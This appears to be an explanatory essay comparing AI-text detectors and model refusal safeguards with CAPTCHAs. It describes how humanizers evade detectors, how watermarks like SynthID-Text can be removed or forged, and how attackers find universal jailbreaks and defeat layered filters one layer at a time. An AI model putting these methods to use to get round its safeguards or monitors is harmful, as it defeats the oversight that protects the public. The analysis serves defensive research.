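*Who Can You Hide Behind?* (Ameen, Rafat and Islam, 2026) reports that when Gemini rewrote 991 AI-written answers in the styles of 55 named authors, the median score from QuillBot's detector fell from 100% to 0%. The researchers did not test an ordinary rewrite for comparison or check whether the answers kept their meaning, so those styles may not have caused the drop.

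Companies sell "humanizers" that they say will do this for anyone. When Jabarian and Imas tested one, GPTZero missed about half or more of the AI passages in most categories, but Pangram still caught nearly all the longer ones. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), a different humanizer lowered Pangram's average score to 0.03–0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The texts there averaged only 180 words before rewriting, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, a detector that catches text from one humanizer may miss text from another.

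An evader can also train a model directly against a detector. *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab* (2026) describes a model that learned to escape detection largely by simplifying its language. A model can escape by avoiding whatever the detector has learned to look for, even if it doesn't write like a good human author.

### How many of the accused are innocent?

The chance that a flagged text is human work depends on both the detector's error rates and how common AI text is.

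Suppose students hand in 1,000 essays, 5% of them AI-written, and a detector catches 90% of the AI essays but also flags 1% of the human ones. It would flag 45 of the 50 AI essays and about 9.5 of the 950 human ones. About 9.5 of the 54.5 accusations, or roughly one in six, would therefore be against students who wrote their own essays.

Evasion makes this worse for honest students. If half the cheaters use a humanizer that always works, the detector catches only 22.5 AI essays but still flags 9.5 human ones. The share of accused students who are innocent rises to 30%, although the detector flags honest students at the same rate as before.

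Better detectors reduce the problem considerably. Zero false alarms among 9,687 texts suggests a true rate below about 0.03%. At that rate, fewer than 1% of the flagged essays in the first example would be human. But those texts came from collections that the researchers trusted to be human-written. On 812 recent news articles that Pangram labelled human, Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5%. Nobody can check whether these are false alarms or AI articles that Pangram missed. The choice of detector also matters a great deal. The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* reports that, in a test by the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, some detectors recognised every human text and others recognised none.

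An average false-alarm rate also doesn't show which students are wrongly flagged. A rate of 1% could mean that every student faces a 1% risk on each essay, or that 95% of students face no risk and the other 5% have one essay in five wrongly flagged. Something like the second case is a real worry. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) points out that detectors may wrongly flag certain groups more often, such as non-native speakers. A second check with the same detector won't clear these students, because it will find the same writing habits in their next essay.

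### Planting a signal

A developer can also create a difference on purpose by adding a watermark, a statistical pattern that the model leaves in its text as it writes and that someone with the right key can check for. Dathathri and colleagues at Google designed SynthID-Text, a watermark the company uses in Gemini. *TextSeal* (2026) still treats it as the state of the art among watermarks of its type.

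A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each according to the probabilities it assigns to the possible tokens. SynthID-Text changes only how each token is drawn.

1. The program combines a secret key with the last four tokens to produce a random-looking number, the seed.
2. The seed gives every possible next token a score of 0 or 1 for each round of a tournament.
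3. The program draws several candidates according to the model's usual probabilities and pairs them off.
4. The candidate with the higher score for that round wins each pair, with ties broken at random. The winners meet in the next round until one is left, and the model writes that token.

To check a text, the program uses the key to recompute the scores and takes their average. Ordinary text averages about 0.5, because its author chose the words independently of the scores.

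A tournament with a single round shows how strong the signal can be. If the two candidates are different tokens, the winner scores 0 only if both do, so its average score is 0.75. Over 200 tokens, that average is about seven standard deviations above chance. If the model is so sure of the next token that both candidates are the same, the average stays at 0.5. If that happens half the time, the overall average is 0.625, only about 3.5 standard deviations above chance. The researchers generally used 30 rounds to get more evidence from each token, though each round adds less than the one before.

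Watermarks therefore work badly on short texts and on answers that leave little choice of words. Dathathri and colleagues note that more advanced models tend to concentrate probability on fewer possible next tokens, which leaves less room for a watermark. Watermarking seems to have little effect on quality. Averaged over the possible seeds, each token keeps its original probability, and there was no sign in the ratings of nearly 20 million live Gemini responses that users noticed a difference.

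Unlike an ordinary detector, a watermark doesn't depend on models continuing to write differently from people. It is also no more likely to falsely flag non-native speakers, because their writing is no more likely than anyone else's to match a secret random pattern. Its main limitation is that it identifies only text from models that add it, so a cheat can use another model.

He may also be able to remove it. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, proved that no watermark can withstand every attacker with limited computing power unless removing it badly damages the text. The proof makes two assumptions about the attacker:

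- **He can judge quality.** Given a prompt and a response, he can tell whether a changed response is at least as good as the one before.
- **He can make small random changes.** Each has a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and a long series of them can reach a wide variety of good responses.

The attacker makes a small random change, keeps it if the text is no worse, and repeats. A watermark has to be rare in unmarked text, so only a small share of all good responses can carry it. Enough of these changes will therefore almost certainly lead to a good response without the mark. The attacker doesn't need the key or even to know which watermark the developer used.

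A longer key doesn't make a watermark harder to remove either. A key protects a signature because an attacker has to produce a valid one, but removing a watermark only requires destroying a pattern. Some watermarks may also be forgeable. Sadasivan and colleagues queried a watermarked model until they had learned enough about its pattern to write text that its detector would attribute to the model.

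The assumption about quality is plausible for most prose and becomes easier to satisfy as models improve, because judging an essay is usually easier than writing one. The assumption about small changes is more doubtful, because some prompts have only a few good answers and small changes may not lead from one to another. Zhang and colleagues reply that a prompt with a single good answer leaves no room for a watermark, but that doesn't settle the case of prompts with a few. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the walk is short enough to be worthwhile.

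In experiments, the attack removed three watermarks from text by Llama 2, a small open model. The average evidence for each watermark fell below the usual threshold for statistical significance, and GPT-4 rated the original texts only slightly better than the new ones. The experiments did not include SynthID-Text, which came out later. The attack preserves a text's quality but not necessarily its meaning. That won't matter to a student who just needs an essay that would get the same grade, but it might matter to somebody who needs to pass on particular facts.

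Paraphrasing preserves more of the meaning. Sadasivan and colleagues cut the detection rate of one watermark from 99.3% to 9.7% by paraphrasing the text repeatedly. Raters thought that 70% to 83% of the paraphrases kept the content well, depending on the model that wrote them. Zhang and colleagues accept that weaker watermarks are still useful, because they catch people who copy and paste and make cheating less convenient for everyone else.

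### Free attempts and costly mistakes

A bot that passes a CAPTCHA 10% of the time can keep trying, but a student whose AI essays escape detection 10% of the time may face a disciplinary hearing after the first failure. At an 18% miss rate, the highest overall rate that Epoch AI found for imitations, a student who handed in five AI essays would have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of escaping detection every time, if the misses were independent. At 48%, the share of Gemini's scientific imitations that Pangram missed, the chance would be about 1 in 40.

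This protection disappears if the student can run his drafts through the detector first and discard the ones that fail, just as a bot discards failed puzzles. Desai and colleagues give Pangram's standard price as 5 cents per 100 words, so checking ten drafts of a 500-word essay costs $2.50. The scores can also be used to train a writing model, much as a CAPTCHA's verdicts can be used to train a solver.

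A school can hide a detector's result from the person being tested more easily than a website can hide the result of a CAPTCHA. The website has to let visitors in as soon as they pass, but a teacher can wait until the end of term to show a student the score, or never show it. Companies that make detectors could help keep results hidden by selling only to institutions. Someone trying to avoid detection could still practise on a substitute, as Team DArgk did, but what fools the substitute may not fool the real detector.

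Detector makers can also train on humanized text. In the 2025 tests by Russell and colleagues, a version of Pangram trained this way caught 29 of the 30 humanized articles and wrongly flagged three of the 30 human ones. The standard version caught 27 and wrongly flagged two. These differences are too small to prove anything, but they illustrate a choice that CAPTCHA designers also face, between letting more machines through and turning more people away. Someone who fails a CAPTCHA gets another puzzle, and a website can tolerate a failure rate of 10%, but someone whom a detector wrongly flags may lose a grade or a contract, and often can't prove that she wrote the text.

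Many people who use AI to write make no attempt to hide it, because they don't know that anyone will check or have no reason to care. A detector that catches nearly all undisguised AI text is therefore useful even if every determined evader gets through. Few attempts to get bots past a CAPTCHA are this easy to stop, because the people who run the bots have already decided to get past it.

People can also use a detector to estimate how common AI writing is, without accusing anyone. Suppose a magazine runs 1,000 submissions through the detector from the earlier example, and it flags 54 or 55 of them. The editors know that it catches 90% of AI texts and flags 1% of human ones, so they can estimate that about 5% of the submissions are AI-written, without deciding which. If writers start using humanizers, the catch rate will fall by an unknown amount and the estimate will be too low, but no honest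 writer will lose a contract because of the error.

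## Is making a model refuse harmful requests the same contest?

Companies that run AI models also have to judge text, but they have to do it during the conversation. They train their models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a biological weapon, and some add separate programs that block harmful questions and answers. A person who knows the subject can usually recognise a harmful request however the user words it. The safeguards have to do the same, and an attacker searches for wordings on which they fail. A jailbreak is a method of getting past the safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on a wide range of harmful requests, so the attacker doesn't need a new one for each question.

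Making a model refuse harmful requests reverses the roles in the CAPTCHA contest. A CAPTCHA protects a website as long as programs do worse than people at the test. With refusals, a program screens the requests, and attackers can exploit any harmful request that a person would recognise but the program misses. If an expert would recognise 99% of disguised harmful requests and the safeguards catch 90%, the defender wants to close that gap of 9 percentage points. AI progress can therefore help the defender by improving the safeguards, but it also helps attackers, who can use models to search for jailbreaks.

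The comparison has limits. A website draws each CAPTCHA at random, so a solver only needs to be good at typical puzzles. A jailbreaker chooses the wording, so the safeguards have to hold against the most effective wording he can find. Even if a model refuses 98.3% of attacks, a jailbreaker who tries 100 times would have an 82% chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent.

Even a perfect reader can't always tell a harmful request from a harmless one. A criminal may ask about a flaw in a program in exactly the same words as the engineer who has to repair it, so a company has to know who is asking to tell the two apart.

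### From minutes to hours

Refusal robustness is how reliably a model declines harmful requests when users try to get round its safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measures it by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. Testers needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse requests on the earlier system and more than 7 hours on the later one, about 40 times as long.

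On the earlier system, the testers used a weakness that was already public, so the 10 minutes exclude the time spent discovering it. On the later system, they had to develop a new jailbreak. Part of the 40-fold difference may therefore come from the second company blocking known jailbreaks, rather than from new ones becoming harder to find. Blocking known jailbreaks is still an improvement, because many attackers would start with them, and the institute expects a novice to need far longer than its experts. Two systems are too few to establish a trend, however, and Davies (2025), who leads the team that takes the measurements, calls time "a pretty rough metric" in *State of Jailbreaks*.

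The results also varied widely within the same period. Davies describes one model that his team took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. Among recent models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to about 5 hours. The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, and the jailbroken answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

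More capable models were not much harder to fool. The UK AI Security Institute compared models' general ability with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and ability explained about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097), a correlation of about 0.31. In the study of AI-written text by Desai and colleagues, ability and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94. The results probably differ because people wrote the competition's attacks specifically to defeat models, while most of the texts in that study were not written to deceive anyone. AI progress makes better defences possible, but the institute attributes the progress on refusals mainly to what companies spend on extra training, separate monitoring programs and quick repairs.

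The institute does not appear to have repeated its comparison since, but individual tests in 2026 also took hours. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that the institute's team got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious hacking query OpenAI supplied for the test. OpenAI's safety document for its next models, *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, often within hours.

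These figures don't show that progress has stopped, because they concern hacking and the earlier ones concern biology. The GPT-5.6 testers could also read the exact policy and the monitoring program's reasoning, and see immediately how the safeguards had labelled each attempt, so an outsider would probably need longer.

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, measured how much it costs to jailbreak four AI models (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, 2026). It combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks on each model. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one of five areas. Finding the first universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and about $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it puts the cost for those two models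 above $14,200.

The government testers had already found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had worked to block them before the launch. FAR.AI's result therefore suggests only that this model resists known techniques. FAR.AI describes its standard as a minimum.

### Filters around the model

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's approach, which puts two programs around the model. The company writes a "constitution", a list of harmful and acceptable kinds of content, then uses it to generate many artificial examples of both and trains the two programs on them. One program reads what the user types, and the other reads the model's answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

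Checking the answer reduces the attacker's freedom. He can word the question in many ways, but a useful answer has to contain the harmful information in some form. To cover a new threat, the company can edit the constitution and generate new examples.

Anthropic invited people to attack a prototype. According to NeuronFeed, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours on it for rewards of up to $15,000, and nobody got it to answer all ten forbidden questions. NeuronFeed also reports that about 95% of jailbreak attempts were blocked. The two results are compatible because an attacker could get one answer without finding a method that worked on all ten questions. Anthropic mentions one universal jailbreak in its bounty programme, probably from a different round of testing.

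An updated version of the first classifiers increased computation by 23.7% and the refusal rate for harmless questions by 0.38 percentage points. These figures don't describe the prototype that withstood the 183 testers. The refusal figure is also imprecise because it represents only 19 additional refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor that needs less computing. A lightweight check looks at all the traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that uses more computing. That classifier reads the answer together with the conversation before it, which makes a disguised answer easier to recognise. The system also uses probes, small programs that look for warning signs in the model's internal activity. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the new system, and no attack got answers to all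 eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. According to a table that the vendor OwnYourAI reproduces from the paper, the system uses 3.5% as much computing as the previous generation, and testers found serious weaknesses at about a quarter of the earlier rate.

The new system refuses 0.05% of live traffic, or one request in 2,000, and some of those refusals are presumably correct. A CAPTCHA that people pass 93% of the time turns away one person in 14. The company could make its filters somewhat stricter and the average user would hardly notice, whereas CAPTCHA designers never had that much room to make their tests harder.

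The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with its safeguards on, using a set of biology requests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it allowed 95.3% of the harmless requests, compared with 99% for Sol. The share of harmful requests that got through therefore fell by about half, while the share of harmless ones refused rose from 1% to almost 5%. Making a CAPTCHA harder involves the same kind of trade-off, since it stops more bots but also more people. Here, the people wrongly stopped are mostly biologists.

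### How to read a developer's scores

OpenAI also tested GPT-6 Astra without the surrounding filters, on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. The model refused 91.5% to 98.3% of them, depending on the subject, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had refused 5.8% to 59%.

That difference greatly overstates the progress. Attacker programs had written the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so Sol was bound to do badly on them, and almost any new model would have done better. Half of the prompts came from an attacker program that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, so Astra had not simply practised on those. But the fairest comparison would be to search for new jailbreaks against each model with equal effort.

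Two other results come closer to this. Astra held up better than earlier models against automated attackers that adapted to each reply over several turns. Four private teams could see where in the safeguards each attempt had failed, but they found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria of unlocking blocked help without making the model less capable. OpenAI's own searches could also use the model's private reasoning and the internal policies. They found new jailbreaks that produced help with attacking software, and the company took measures against them.

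Robustness can also fall from one model to the next. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026, and in early tests they resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). According to the system card, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI made both models refuse more high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". Infobae adds that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. OpenAI recovered some of the lost resistance by making the models refuse more, much as a CAPTCHA designer might add distortion.

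### A lasting defence or a higher price?

OpenAI does not claim to have a permanent defence. It thinks universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and it aims to make finding them take considerable time and effort. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems. Davies reports that each time defenders improved, his team developed more sophisticated attacks, and he thinks companies are still a long way from solving the problem.

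CAPTCHA designers could only use tests that people could pass, and people's abilities hardly changed while programs improved. Companies that defend a model don't have this limit, because they can also improve the system that judges requests. But they have no equivalent of key length in cryptography, which can be increased to make attacks predictably harder.

Independent layers of protection are the nearest substitute. Suppose a model and two filters each miss 10% of attacks. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.1% of attacks get past all three, so an attacker needs about 1,000 attempts on average. If each layer refuses 0.05% of harmless requests, the three together refuse at most 0.15%. By comparison, three rounds of a CAPTCHA that people pass 93% of the time would turn away about 20% of people.

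This advantage shrinks if the attacker can tell which layer stopped him. He can then work on one layer at a time, with about 10 attempts on each. If his solution for each layer still works when he moves on to the next, he needs about 30 attempts instead of 1,000. Real safeguards are not this simple, but the example shows why privileged access may have helped the government testers so much, and why a company has reason to hide the details of a refusal.

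Layers of defense may also share blind spots if a company trains them all on similar examples. To make this less likely, OpenAI trains its model's refusals on biology separately from its filters.

The evidence so far suggests that getting a model to comply with harmful requests now takes more effort. For some models and subjects it takes much more, but companies have to keep working to maintain that difficulty.

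### When one success is enough

Often a website only needs to raise an attacker's costs. By the break-even rule, somebody who sells e-mail accounts for 0.8 cents each stops when each one costs more than that to open. With a jailbreak, however, the attacker pays once and can then reuse it. If a jailbreak takes seven hours of expert work at $100 an hour, it costs $700, or 70 cents per request over 1,000 requests. A criminal group that hopes to extort $100,000 from one company could easily afford the $700, and somebody who wants to kill large numbers of people may not care about profit.

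Rare failures can also matter more for a model's safeguards than for a spam filter. A filter that stops 99% of spam removes about 99% of the harm. Suppose 100 people seriously want help with a weapon, and each has a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards. The chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. The safeguards still help, because without them success would be almost certain. But if a single success could do most of the damage, blocking 99% of the attackers removes only about 37% of the risk.

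One objection is that a single harmful answer does not give an attacker a weapon. OpenAI expects that someone trying to cause biological harm would need repeated, tailored help with problems over many steps, so frequent refusals or bans would hinder them. A serious hacking operation takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges, and OpenAI argues that the attacker's effort would grow exponentially if each one needed its own jailbreak.

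OpenAI's argument holds only if a failure ends the whole attempt. Suppose an attack takes 50 steps, and each has a 90% chance of getting through. If one refusal leads to a ban and the attacker has to start again, he completes all 50 steps in about 0.5% of attempts. If he can reword the step that failed and continue, he needs about 56 requests on average. The argument therefore depends on how quickly OpenAI acts against accounts.

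A universal jailbreak largely removes this obstacle, because the attacker can use the same method at every step. OpenAI used an automated search to find one that barely affected GPT-5.6 Sol's ability. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it.

An attacker who fully jailbreaks a model may still be unable to cause a disaster. The UK AI Security Institute cautions that its tests measure whether a model complies, not whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. The attacker may also need materials, equipment and practical skill. These obstacles make disaster less likely, but the company does not control them, and a more capable model may help the attacker overcome some of them.

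The industry has begun to rate jailbreaks by how useful they are to attackers. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, published a draft system for rating jailbreaks that get models to help with hacking. It scores each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it covers, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. Added ability matters most, and it scores zero if the attacker could do as well with existing tools. A jailbreak that lets a model knock a website offline may therefore score low, because criminals already sell that service.

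### What a monitored service can do

A company that runs a model on its own computers has much more information than a website has when a stranger solves a CAPTCHA. It has the whole conversation, and usually an account that it can connect to earlier ones. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes how, since June 2026, Anthropic has had Claude assess many conversations for harm after each answer. On Claude Fable 5, these assessments caught 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

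These flags don't block anything, and they would be a poor basis for automatic bans. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful and 1% of harmless ones get a flag. In a million conversations, Claude would flag about 78 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. But searching for a jailbreak usually takes many attempts, and many flags on one account are much stronger evidence than a single flag. A biologist could also collect many flags, so Anthropic still has to look at what the person is doing. The company accepts that the system may miss people who try to avoid it.

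Official testers are allowed to fail as often as they like. The Indian Express describes experts who sent a model thousands of automated prompts before it complied. An ordinary customer who did this might lose the account long before succeeding, so measurements of expert time leave out some of the difficulty a real attacker faces. The size of that omission depends on how easily the attacker can open another account.

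The company can also repair its safeguards for everyone at once. The jailbreak that OpenAI's search found for GPT-5.6 Sol let the model complete 10% of the benchmark tasks with the early safeguards on, and none after OpenAI strengthened them. That result covers only one attack, but the company can keep old jailbreaks and test every later model on them. It did not find that GPT-6 Astra had become more vulnerable to those it tried.

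In a case from October 2026, a layer of filters made up for a model's failure to refuse harmful requests until OpenAI could correct the model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early version, with the biology filters switched off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading safety screening. Every version with the full safeguards always refused them. After SecureBio reported its first findings on 30 October, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request in the test even without the filters. It released the model on 17 November.

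When criminals and honest experts make the same requests, the company can check who is asking. With its ordinary safeguards, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write test code showing that a software flaw is exploitable. For users whom OpenAI had vetted, it completed 92%. This approach relies on the user's identity instead of the wording of the request, so it can fail if a thief steals a vetted account. OpenAI therefore requires vetted individual users to turn on extra account security.

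### Where the advantages disappear

None of this helps once the developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone can then run a copy on their own computer, where the developer can't see requests, suspend users or fix weaknesses. Users can also switch off any separate filters. They may not even need a jailbreak, because cheap, basic techniques remove the refusals trained into the model, according to the UK AI Security Institute. An attacker who steals a private model's weights can do all of this too.

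A developer could try to leave out the dangerous knowledge by removing certain material from the training data. The institute has seen early evidence that this can prevent a model from learning harmful skills while still letting it learn useful ones, but it is not yet clear how precisely the method works. It would be hardest to apply where the harmful and useful skills are the same, as they often are in finding software flaws.

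Some companies also give up part of the advantage by letting paying customers train a model further or use it without some of the filters, which may open weaknesses that are hard to close. Attackers can choose among companies, too. In FAR.AI's test, someone whom Claude Fable 5 refused could have found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 for about $58. An attacker could also split a project among several companies so that none sees enough of it to become suspicious.

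Strong safeguards on the leading models can still delay misuse. At the end of 2025, the institute cited outside estimates that open models were four to eight months behind the best private ones. If that is right, and if every company ahead of the open models protects its models well, a dangerous new ability would take about that long to become widely available. Some researchers call this delay an "adaptation buffer", because defenders can use it to prepare. A few months may be enough to fix many of the software flaws a new model can find, but probably not to develop and distribute a new vaccine.
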